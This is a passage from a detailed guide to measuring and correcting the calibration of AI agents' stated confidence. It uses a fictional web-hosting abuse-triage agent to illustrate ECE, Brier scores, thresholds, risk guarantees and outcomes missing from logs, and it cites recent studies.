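| ± 5 points | 323 | 3,230 |
| ± 2 points | 2,017 | 20,170 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The numbers in the last column are large because only one decision in ten is a suspension. Collecting enough cases for the bottom row would take more than two months of reports.

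A cheaper method is to sample suspensions at a higher rate than other decisions. With the same 1,000 expert reviews, the company could audit 323 of the month's 1,000 suspensions and 677 of the 9,000 other decisions. To calculate overall figures, the analyst counts each audited suspension 3.1 times (1,000 / 323) and each of the other audited decisions 13.3 times (9,000 / 677). This works only if the company records each group's sampling rate.

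Calibration is hard to judge in small groups. The 95% interval for the shops (20 right out of 40) is 0.35 to 0.65, and the interval for other customers is 0.72 to 0.91. These don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. But an analyst who checks 20 perfectly calibrated groups should expect about one to fall outside its 95% interval by chance. A surprising result in one group is therefore a reason to audit more of that group next month before anyone rewrites the agent.

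ECE also tends to overstate miscalibration in small samples, because chance pushes each group's share of correct decisions above or below the true value and ECE counts both as error. A perfectly calibrated agent with the same three levels of confidence would average an ECE of about 0.014 in audits of 1,000 decisions and about 0.045 in audits of 100. The measured 0.053 therefore indicates real miscalibration in the larger audit, but would be almost no evidence of it in the smaller one.

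*Beyond Confidence* uses the bootstrap to calculate intervals for scores like these. The analyst draws 1,000 records at random from the audit, putting each back before drawing the next, and recalculates the score. The analyst repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval shows how much the score varies, but it doesn't remove ECE's upward bias.

### Bins and bands

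The invented agent uses only three confidence values, so its decisions are easy to group. If an agent uses many values, the analyst has to sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and the choice of bins can change the ECE. Suppose 150 of the 200 verdicts at 0.65 had been right, making the agent underconfident there. With three groups, the ECE would be 0.035 + 0.018 + 0.020 = 0.073. If the analyst put 0.65 and 0.85 in one bin, its mean confidence would be 0.770 and its share right 0.774. The overconfidence at 0.85 would nearly cancel the underconfidence at 0.65, and the ECE would fall to 0.037 even though the agent's decisions were the same.

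Narrower bins avoid some of this cancelling but hold fewer cases, so chance has more influence. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that picks the number of bins automatically. It adds bins until the share of correct answers no longer rises consistently from each bin to the next.

Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that if a model's confidence can take any value in some range, every estimate of the squared form of the ECE will be badly wrong for some possible pattern of results, however large the sample. If each confidence occurs only once, the analyst has one verdict at 0.9137 and can't tell whether such verdicts are right 91% of the time. Any estimate has to assume that verdicts at nearby confidences have similar error rates, which is usually sensible.

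Their own measure, rankECE, makes this assumption without using bins. The analyst sorts the cases by confidence and subtracts each confidence from its result, which gives 0.1 for a right verdict at 0.9 and −0.9 for a wrong one. The analyst then multiplies each difference by its neighbour's and averages the products. If the agent is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel on average. If it is overconfident in some range, wrong verdicts there are more common than its confidence implies, and the average rises above zero.

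The difficulty is smaller for agents that state their confidence as a number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for a confidence between 0 and 100, and the models each used only 15 to 28 different values. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. The analyst can treat each common value as its own group, as in the audit.

Using exact confidence values also ensures that the three parts of the Brier score add up to the full score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that when stated confidences varied within a bin, the sum of the parts differed from the true score by 0.003 to 0.006. The hosting company's reliability term is only 0.0035, so an error of that size could exceed it.

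A log that records confidence only as high, medium or low supports fewer calculations. If the agent had labelled the 0.95 group "high", the company could still find that 88% of the agent's "high" verdicts were right, and that they were right more often than its "low" ones. But it couldn't calculate an ECE or a Brier score, because both require a stated probability. Assigning 0.95 to "high" afterwards would only test the analyst's choice of number.

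An auditor can check a confidence band with a defined range, but only roughly. If an agent gets 440 of 500 decisions right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 0.85 to 0.91. An auditor then can't rule out that the label "high" is accurate if it means 0.9 or more. But if the log contains the agent's actual confidence of 0.95, the same results show that the agent is overconfident.

### Correcting the confidence

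The simplest response to the audit is recalibration, in which software replaces the agent's confidence with a corrected one. Based on the audit, 0.95 becomes 0.88, 0.85 becomes 0.79, and 0.65 stays the same. The corrected numbers will match the audit perfectly because the company took them from it, so the company has to test them on held-out records, which were not used to make the correction. It could fit the correction on half of the audited cases and test it on the other half, or test it on next month's audit.

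If an agent reports many different confidence values, the company fits a curve to correct them. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and temperature scaling adjusts a single number that makes all confidences more or less extreme. Isotonic regression allows any curve in which a higher original confidence never gets a lower corrected one. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) compared temperature scaling and isotonic regression on language models' classifications of conflict data from West Africa. Isotonic regression cut Brier scores by 17.2% on average for Nigeria and 27.7% for Cameroon, while temperature scaling changed them by less than 0.001.

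The hosting company can't expect gains like that, because a correction can remove at most the reliability part of the Brier score. That part is 0.00353, or 2.3% of the total score of 0.1516.

The correction can work better if it also uses the verdict. A confidence of 0.95 then becomes 0.70 for "abusive" verdicts and 0.925 for "not abusive" verdicts. Resolution rises from 0.0077 to 0.0117 because the new numbers separate two groups that the agent's confidence had mixed. Under the existing rule, an "abusive" verdict at 0.70 goes to a human, so the correction would stop all automatic suspensions and give reviewers about 1,000 more cases a month.

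Zhang and colleagues used much more of the record. They trained a simple model on 48 measurements from an agent's run, such as how the probabilities of its words changed between steps. On a set of very hard exam questions, the model's confidence scores had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence. AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so the new scores were far better calibrated but hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The method also needs word-by-word probabilities, which not every provider returns.

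### Choosing the threshold

The company's 0.9 threshold implies a judgement about costs, whether or not anyone made it deliberately. Let *p* be the probability that a site is abusive, *W* the cost of suspending an innocent customer, and *D* the cost of leaving an abusive site online until a human looks at it. Suspending at once costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average, and waiting costs *p* × *D*. Suspension is cheaper when

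*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

A threshold of 0.9 is right if a wrongful suspension costs nine times as much as the delay, since 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. But this holds only if *p* is the true probability, and when the agent reports 0.95, the true probability is about 0.70. For every 100 such cases, suspending immediately costs 30 × 9 = 270 units for the 30 wrongful suspensions, while waiting costs 70 × 1 = 70 units for the 70 justified suspensions it delays. Waiting is therefore cheaper unless the reviewers' time costs more than two units per case.

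Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the same formula to security triage, but with the weights reversed. They count a missed attack as ten times worse than a false alarm, so an alert should go to an analyst once the probability of an attack exceeds 1 / 11, or about 0.09. In their simulation with one of two conventional classifiers, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 1 / 11, with recalibrated probabilities, cut missed attacks from 23,693 to 2,286. False alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396, but the total number of errors, with each missed attack counted ten times, fell by 83%.

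The study didn't test the uncorrected probabilities at the new threshold, so recalibration may have contributed little of this. Its additional rule to escalate cases with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 has no effect, because those cases are already far above the 0.09 threshold. The study used a single dataset and no real analysts. These limitations don't affect the threshold formula, but the accuracy of its result depends on the costs and probabilities used.

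The hosting company should also use the formula to reconsider the reports it closes. Suppose a missed abusive site does 20 times as much harm as a review costs. The company should then close a report without review only if the chance of abuse is below 5%. Even at a confidence of 0.95, 7.5% of the "not abusive" verdicts are wrong, so all 4,000 of those monthly closures would need human review. A company that can't afford this can at least have reviewers check the closures with the lowest corrected confidence.

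### Guaranteeing an error rate

An audit gives an estimate, and some companies will want a guarantee. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, studies a method that lets a system act only when it can keep wrong automatic actions below a chosen rate. In the tests, a language model received alerts from attacks and had to identify the attack technique from a short list. For a target of 5%, the method works like this:

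1. Collect 200 alerts whose technique is known. For each, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right technique.
2. Sort the scores and take the 191st smallest as the cutoff, because 0.95 × 201 = 190.95.
3. For a new alert, list every technique with a score at or below the cutoff. Act automatically if the list contains exactly one technique, and otherwise pass the alert to an analyst.

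The method leaves the right technique off the list at most 5% of the time. A wrong automatic action can happen only when the right technique is missing, so the limit covers those actions too. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, but the method assumes exchangeability, which means that the 200 known alerts and the new one come from the same process and any order of them was equally likely. The 5% limit applies to the average over the samples the company might have drawn, so the error rate from one unlucky sample can exceed it. Li tested six models on three datasets with four targets, and 65 of the 72 combinations stayed within the target on all five random splits of the data. At the 5% target, the systems correctly handled an average of 83.4% of alerts without an analyst.

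However, the 5% is a share of all alerts, including those the system passes on, so a system that never acts meets any target. In one combination, the model acted on only 9.9% of alerts and was wrong in 36.3% of those. These errors made up 3.6% of all alerts, which is within the target.

The hosting company could get the same misleading assurance. Its wrongful suspensions are 30 of 1,000 audited decisions, or 3%, so it could truthfully claim to keep them below 5% of decisions even though 30% of suspended customers are innocent.

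Li's remedy is to require the system to act on a minimum share of cases. If wrong actions are at most *α* of all cases and the system acts on at least *ρ* of them, then at most *α* / *ρ* of its actions are wrong. With *α* = 0.05 and *ρ* = 0.8, that is 6.25%. The hosting company suspends accounts in only 10% of cases, so a 5% target would guarantee only that at most half of its suspensions are wrong. To guarantee that at most 5% of suspensions are wrong, it would need a target of 0.5%. With 200 known cases, the cutoff would then be the largest of the 200 scores, and one odd case could stop most automatic suspensions.

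Li's experiments also left out harmless traffic, so they don't show how often a system mistakes it for an attack. The equivalent for the hosting company would be a test on abusive sites only. A company that wants to protect innocent customers should calculate the guarantee for suspensions directly. It can set the rule first, audit a fresh random sample of suspensions, and allow automatic suspension only while the upper end of the interval for the error rate is below its limit.

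### Starting again after a change

These figures describe one version of the agent on one mix of cases. A new language model can change both which verdicts are right and how confidently the agent states them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant tends to harm calibration even when it improves accuracy. They found no calibration results in the public documents for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a company that changes models has to measure calibration again itself.

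Changing the prompt can matter as much. When Dai and Wang changed only the scale models used to state their confidence, accuracy stayed about the same, but the confidence became better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100 for every model, and a scale from 60 to 100 worked much worse. An engineer who reworded the confidence question could therefore make the 0.9 rule less reliable without changing many verdicts, and a test of accuracy alone wouldn't detect the problem.

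Thresholds don't carry over reliably either. Li set the cutoff on one dataset and used it on another in eight trials. Wrong automatic actions stayed below 5% in all of them, but in the worst trial the system handled only 4.3% of alerts correctly and passed nearly all the rest to analysts.

The company can shorten the new measurement by running the new version on the logged inputs of the 1,000 audited cases and comparing its verdicts with the outcomes the experts already established. This is a fair first test if nobody used those cases to tune the new version, but it fails wherever the new version requests a page or lookup that the old one never saved.

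The company also needs a fresh audit of live decisions, and should send every suspension to a human until it has one. If 59 randomly chosen suspension verdicts all prove right, an error rate of 5% or more is unlikely, because an agent with that rate would get 59 right in a row less than 5% of the time. The agent reaches about 33 such verdicts a day, so collecting 59 would take two days, but the company should spread the sample over a longer period if weekends bring different complaints. If the audit finds even one error, the company needs a larger sample. The audits must also continue between releases, because spammers keep changing their methods.

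## How well agents' stated confidence matches their results

The hosting company's fictional agent is overconfident by about five percentage points. Real agents have been much more overconfident in tests. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 hard programming tasks to agents built on three leading models of the time. After each attempt, a second agent using the same model reviewed the code and estimated the probability that it was correct.

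| Model | Average estimate | Tasks solved | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three models were far too optimistic, and their estimates hardly distinguished working code from broken code. Asking several models would not have helped, because when they estimated their chances before starting, all three predicted the same result on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Newer models may do better, but the developers' documents that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined contain no calibration results.

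### Five ways to obtain a confidence

Very different procedures can produce a confidence of 0.95, so an analyst can't interpret the number without knowing which one the company used.

| Method | Procedure | Cost | What to log with the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent | The prompt requests a probability along with the verdict | A few extra words of output | The exact question, the scale, and when in the run the agent answered |
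| Read token probabilities | Software combines the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its verdict | Almost nothing, if the provider returns them | Which tokens, how the software combined them, and the model's randomness setting |
| Repeat the run | The agent handles the case several times, and the confidence is the share of runs that reach the most common verdict | Ten runs cost ten times as much as one | Every run's verdict, the randomness setting, and whether each run searched afresh |
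| Train a predictor | A separate model learns from traces with known outcomes which runs tend to succeed | Some hundreds of runs with known outcomes | The predictor's version, its inputs, and the runs it learned from |
| Train the agent | Training rewards the agent for confidence that matches its results | A training run, and a model the company is able to train | The model release, the reward formula and the training cases |

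An agent's calibration can depend on when it is asked for its confidence. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked research agents to state their confidence after their last search and again after writing the answer. The agents had the same evidence both times, yet the earlier number had the lower calibration error in all four models tested. The later number also depended heavily on the earlier one, so a log that records both doesn't contain two independent estimates. When the researchers altered a model's internal state at the earlier number, the later number shifted about five times as much as when they altered the state at the answer.

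The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. When Kaddour's team told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but the cost of a review more than doubled, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by about the same amount for working and broken code, so a statistical correction of the original estimates would have achieved the same improvement without the extra expense.

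*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports evidence that training a model on human preferences can harm the calibration of its token probabilities, although these look more objective than its stated confidence. Token probabilities can also mislead when the agent writes its reasons before its verdict. Once it has written that the page imitates a bank, the word "abusive" is almost certain to follow, even if the reason is mistaken. The result also depends on how the probabilities are combined. If a verdict consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.88, their product is 0.84. Their geometric mean, which *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) uses for numerical answers, is 0.91. The hosting company's rule would send the case to a human at 0.84 but suspend the account at 0.91.

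Repeating a run measures whether the agent is consistent, not whether it is right. When the hosting company reran the shop's case 20 times, the agent returned "abusive" in 19 of them. That verdict was wrong, but counting agreement would give it a confidence of 0.95, because the same misleading complaint influenced every run. Repetition also takes much more computation. Running each of the month's 10,000 reports ten times would take 100,000 runs. The company could instead rerun only the 1,000 cases where the verdict would trigger a suspension, nine more times each, which would add 9,000 runs.

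In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with measures based on repeated runs, using agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. For the two models they ran repeatedly, the confidence stated at the end of a single run separated right answers from wrong ones better than any of ten measures based on eight runs. On a third set of expert-level exam questions, some of the repeated-run measures did better. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* also found an advantage for agreement among repeated answers, so a company can't assume that either method will suit its own cases.

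### Confidence in a step and in the whole task

To judge the shop's page correctly, the agent has to load the page that visitors see, read its form correctly, and work out whether the bank permits the form. Suppose these steps succeed in 95%, 90% and 90% of cases, and the agent's confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77 for the whole task, lower than the confidence in any single step.

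The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that success at one step makes success at another neither more nor less likely. That is rarely true of an agent. Take 1,000 cases in which the page fails to load properly 50 times and the agent misreads the form 100 times. Independence would imply that both steps succeed in 855 cases. But if the misreadings include all 50 badly loaded pages, both steps succeed in 900. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the general formula for two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

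P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two successes, and it is zero if they are independent. In the example, *ρ* is 0.69, which adds 0.045 to the product, 0.855, to give 0.90.

The chance that all three steps succeed can be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.90, depending on how the failures overlap. This range widens quickly as steps are added. For 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.36, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 0.95. So even if the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated at every step, an analyst can infer very little from it about whether a long run will succeed.

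Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact chance that every step succeeds if each rate is measured only on cases where all earlier steps succeeded. In the two-step example, the agent reads the form correctly in 900 of the 950 cases where the page loads, or 94.7%, and 0.95 × 0.947 = 0.90. An agent can also reach the right verdict after a step fails, by retrying a failed lookup or by misreading a page and getting lucky.

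Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Successes tended to occur together for both models they tested, so beyond the first few steps, multiplying the step probabilities gave an estimate below the real success rate. Because this kind of dependence makes the estimate too low, it can't explain why agents are overconfident. Explaining that requires examining the stated confidences themselves.

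Confidence stated partway through a run is also a poor guide to the result. Halfway through the web research tasks, none of the measures that Li and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, the agents' stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85. The researchers explain that agents often abandon one line of search for another, so an early confidence may refer to a path the agent later drops. They detected such switches in 87% of runs on one benchmark. In command-line tasks, where earlier actions change the system and are harder to abandon, halfway confidence was more informative, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. For its 0.9 rule, the hosting company should use only the confidence in the final verdict that the agent states at the end of the run, and should store any step confidences in separate fields.

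In the same experiments, restarting a run whenever its final confidence was below 0.9, up to a limit of ten runs, made the agents more accurate than interrupting them midway. But a log that contains only the last attempt can mislead readers, because it omits the earlier attempts that fell below 0.9. Suppose an agent always misjudges a certain kind of page but states a confidence of 0.9 or more in 20% of runs. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts reaches 0.9 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The log should therefore include every attempt and its confidence.

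### Tools that raise or lower confidence

Many of an agent's steps bring in outside material, and the type of material seems to affect how confident the agent becomes. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One answered from memory, one was instructed to use a tool, and one was both instructed and trained to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program that runs code for mathematics. The table gives each version's average confidence on questions that all three got wrong, so lower numbers are better.

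| Questions | Tool | From memory | With tool | With tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (facts) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a search nearly always returns something, with no sign that the model's answer is wrong, whereas code that fails produces an error message.

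This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, since every search question was about facts and every code question was about mathematics. The improvement with code is also modest, as the model's average confidence when it was wrong was still at least 0.868. Search did improve accuracy on NQ, where the trained version with search answered 43.1% of questions correctly, compared with 15.5% from memory.

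The hosting company's agent relies mostly on tools that supply evidence, such as the page viewer and the account lookup. A screenshot with a bank's logo could make the agent more confident without making it more accurate. The company could add a tool that compares a page's source code with the bank's published plug-in and returns a definite match or mismatch. Nobody has shown that this check would improve the agent's calibration. If the log records which tools ran, the company can compare audited cases with and without the check.

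### Predicting success from the whole run

Another approach is to look for signs of trouble in the trace instead of using the agent's stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues used 48 measurements, including how much token probabilities change between steps, how much they fluctuate within a step, their values at the start and end of the run, and the number of steps the agent took. They estimated the chance of success with a logistic regression, which weights each measurement and converts the total into a probability.

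They tested it on eight benchmarks, from simple factual questions to GAIA, whose tasks require planning and several tools. The table shows results for factual questions (SimpleQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The middle row for each benchmark uses token probabilities from the agent's last step, corrected by temperature scaling.

| Benchmark | Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
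|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Agent's statement | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| SimpleQA | Last step, corrected | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| SimpleQA | Predictor | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | Agent's statement | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| GPQA | Last step, corrected | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| GPQA | Predictor | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |

The predictor clearly beats the agent's stated confidence, but the much simpler correction achieves most of the gain in ECE. The predictor's better AUROC is stronger evidence that the whole run contains useful information, because rescaling the last step's numbers could not produce it. Small differences in ECE deserve little weight here because a language model judged which answers were right, and it agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases they checked.

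A predictor trained on one kind of task may fail on another. One trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.304 on GPQA, about three times that of a predictor trained on GPQA. On HotpotQA, however, its ECE was 0.070, slightly better than that of a predictor trained on HotpotQA. A predictor trained on seven of the benchmarks together had the best ECE on GAIA, at 0.118, but one trained directly on GAIA had a better AUROC and Brier score.

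The hosting company's 1,000 audited decisions would be enough to try this, since Zhang's team got stable results from 100 to 400 runs. But the company can use an audited decision only if its trace includes the token probabilities from the original run.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also train the agent to state more accurate confidence, usually with a reward based on a scoring rule such as the Brier score. Xuan and colleagues found that combining this with a reward for right answers can lower accuracy. In one version, a right answer with confidence *c* earned 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong answer earned −*c*². Both earn nothing at zero confidence, so an agent that always states zero avoids any penalty but gains little by improving its answers. ECE on NQ fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. When the researchers changed the formula so that right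 answers always earned at least 1 and wrong ones at most 0, accuracy was 45.5% and ECE was 0.303.

Xu and colleagues used a reward based on the agent's stated confidence, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent gains this amount, *c*, if it is right and loses it if it is wrong. Across eight sets of questions, average ECE fell from 0.518 to 0.178 without a loss of accuracy. Unlike the Brier score, the formula doesn't reward the agent for stating its true probability of being right. If a verdict has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.6*c* − 0.4*c* = 0.2*c*, so the agent does best by stating 0.9 or more. Under the hosting company's rule, an agent that followed this incentive would suspend accounts on verdicts only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. This is a good reason to record the reward formula along with the model release.

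These experiments reward confidence in a finished answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Hathidara instead had an agent state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. Training compared each estimate with the attempt's final result. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and worked in ALFWorld, text adventure games (TextWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop).

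| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC from step number and text length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The trained agent's AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, which is a large improvement. But the last column shows that a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output does better in two of the three environments, because long attempts are likely to fail. After Hathidara removed the influence of both variables, the trained agent's AUROC was still 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so it had learned more than those two variables capture.

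### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent's confidence can be low because the task is hard or because this attempt is going badly. To separate the two, Hathidara trained an agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld and had it try each task several times.

When he compared different tasks using confidence from the first three steps, AUROC was 0.825 before training. It rose to between 0.848 and 0.897 under four versions of the reward, but only one of the increases was statistically clear. When he compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, with no detectable improvement. Training mainly led the agent to recognise hard tasks sooner. In a separate check before training, with randomness switched off, the agent stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks.

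This makes sense, because a task's description already shows much of its difficulty, while all attempts at the same task start out looking the same. The comparison within tasks uses few cases, since most tasks had only successes or only failures. In TextWorld, though, the trained agent became somewhat better at spotting failing attempts early.

At the hosting company, an agent like this could learn that complaints about payment plug-ins are difficult and send them to a human, but it might still be unable to tell when it had misread a particular shop's page. If so, it would be a mistake to run the case twice and trust the more confident run.

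Good ranking also does not establish calibration, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. The agents with an AUROC of 0.85 at the end of their web research had an ECE of 0.34 and were still heavily overconfident. Conversely, a low ECE does not establish good ranking. In ALFWorld, training reduced ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the agent learning that it usually fails.

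### From the laboratory to a live log

The result most likely to apply to other agents is that those without special training were overconfident in most of these tests. A company should expect the same of its own agent until an audit shows otherwise. How overconfident the agent is will differ, because that depends on how hard its tasks are. An agent that solves 22% of its tasks can be overconfident by up to 78 percentage points. The hosting company's agent is right 80.7% of the time, so its average confidence can be at most 19.3 points too high.

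The ranking of the methods is less certain. Most of the training experiments used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and tested them on short questions with a known answer or in simulated environments with a clear end. Nobody in those tests was trying to deceive the agent, as people who run fake login pages do. The hosting company also learns whether a verdict was right only through its audits.

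Recalibrating for a new mix of cases may not require starting from scratch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a study in which about 50 labelled cases restored most of a model's calibration. The method assumes that the confidences still rank the new cases well, which wasn't true when Zhang's predictor moved from factual questions to science. Fifty cases are also too few to check whether the recalibration worked. If 35 of 50 verdicts are right, the 95% interval for the true share of correct verdicts runs from 0.56 to 0.81.

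The hosting company can use its own audit to choose a method. For each of the 1,000 audited cases, it can store the agent's final stated confidence, the token probabilities if its provider returns them, and the agreement among five runs made with the suspension tool disconnected. It then compares how well each measure distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones, treating "abusive" and "not abusive" verdicts separately. Finally, it recalibrates the best measure and tests it on the next month's audit.

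## When outcomes are missing or wrong

The calibration table assumes that experts established the right verdict in all 1,000 audited cases. In a real log, most decisions never get an outcome. The outcomes that are recorded usually come from a customer complaint, a message from a bank, or an employee who happens to look at a case again, and some of them are wrong.

### How outcomes reach the log

The hosting company has five ways to find out whether the agent was right.

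| Source | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal by the customer | Wrongful suspensions | Innocent customers who don't appeal; all wrongly closed reports |
| Another complaint about the same site | Wrongly closed reports | Abuse whose victims don't notice it or give up |
| Later event, such as a bank tracing a theft to the site | Wrongly closed reports about serious abuse | Wrongful suspensions, because an offline site produces no further events |
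| Human review before the action | Wrong "abusive" verdicts with a confidence below 0.9 | Errors in every suspension and closure that the rule makes without a human |
| Random audit | Errors of every kind | Rare errors that the sample happens to leave out; mistakes that the experts share |

Someone whose report is wrongly closed may not complain again. The person who complained about the dance school's spam was told that the company had found no problem, and may have deleted the next batch without reporting it. A wrongly suspended customer may also leave without appealing. A florist whose site goes offline the week before Mother's Day may move to another host the same afternoon because that is faster than an appeal. Her record then looks the same as that of a spammer who left because the company had caught him.

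### What the appeals leave out

In the invented example, the company suspends 1,000 accounts a month, 100 of the customers appeal, and 60 of them win. The company can truthfully report that it reverses 6% of its suspensions, or that 60% of appeals succeed. The random audit puts the error rate near 30%. If that figure is exact and the company decides every appeal correctly, the month looks like this:

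| | Appealed | Did not appeal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent customers | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Abusive customers | 40 | 660 | 700 |
| All suspensions | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 6% figure is too low because it counts every unappealed suspension as correct, including 240 suspensions of innocent customers. The 60% figure is too high because innocent customers are more likely to appeal than abusive ones. In this example, the rates were 20% and 5.7%.

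Both figures can also change while the agent stays the same. If the company replaced its appeal form with a phone line, perhaps only 20 customers would appeal and 15 would win. The reversal rate would fall to 1.5% and the success rate would rise to 75%, but 300 innocent customers would still be offline. The same caution applies to the reversal rates that real platforms publish.

The low reversal rate can be especially misleading in a calibration check. If an analyst counts every unreversed suspension as correct, 94% of suspensions appear correct. The agent's stated confidence was 0.95, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated.

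Without the audit, the company would know that 60 suspensions were wrong and 40 were right, but nothing about the other 900. From the appeals alone, it could conclude only that the error rate was between 6%, if all 900 were right, and 96%, if all were wrong. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) builds on worst-case bounds of this kind, which Charles Manski introduced.

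### Selective labels

In machine learning, a label is a known right answer. A company has selective labels when it knows the outcomes of only some decisions, and the decisions themselves affect which ones. At the hosting company, an "abusive" verdict at 0.8 leads to a human review, which provides an outcome. A "not abusive" verdict closes the report, so the company usually never learns the outcome.

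Lending has the same problem, because a lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls facing this problem when he advised a company that made very small loans. When an AI system would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the company could use the repayment record to check whether the system was right, but it had no such record when the system would have granted a loan that the officer had refused.

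Recording more cases with known outcomes doesn't solve this problem. As their number grows, the error rate among them settles at P(verdict wrong | outcome known). Chen and colleagues distinguish this from P(verdict wrong), the rate the company wants. Ten years of appeals would give the company a very precise estimate of the error rate among cases with known outcomes, rather than among all cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) connects this to the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems reach an appropriate level of accuracy. An assessor who uses only observed outcomes could wrongly conclude that a system meets that requirement.

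One proposed solution is to use experts' decisions in place of the missing outcomes. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which of more than 15,000 calls a year to investigate. Data on whether a child later went into care outside the home were available only if staff had investigated. The researchers propose that where experts consistently decline to investigate, that decision should be treated as correct.

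This may be reasonable for experienced hotline staff, although the paper acknowledges that experts can share a misconception. Treating the hosting company's agent the same way would be circular, because its most consistent closures would count as right by definition. In the shop's case, the agent returned the same wrong verdict in 19 of 20 runs, so that verdict would count as right.

### Five patterns of missing outcomes

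How much missing outcomes distort measured calibration depends on which ones are missing. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a medical prediction model on 10,000 cases and hid the outcomes in five ways. They made the model perfectly calibrated, so any apparent miscalibration had to come from the hidden outcomes. In the table, a positive case is one in which the predicted event occurs.

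| Outcomes that remain visible | AUROC (true value 0.84) | Share of positive predictions that were right (true value 0.75) | Apparent calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Mostly cases that are hard to predict | 0.68 | 0.63 | Correct |
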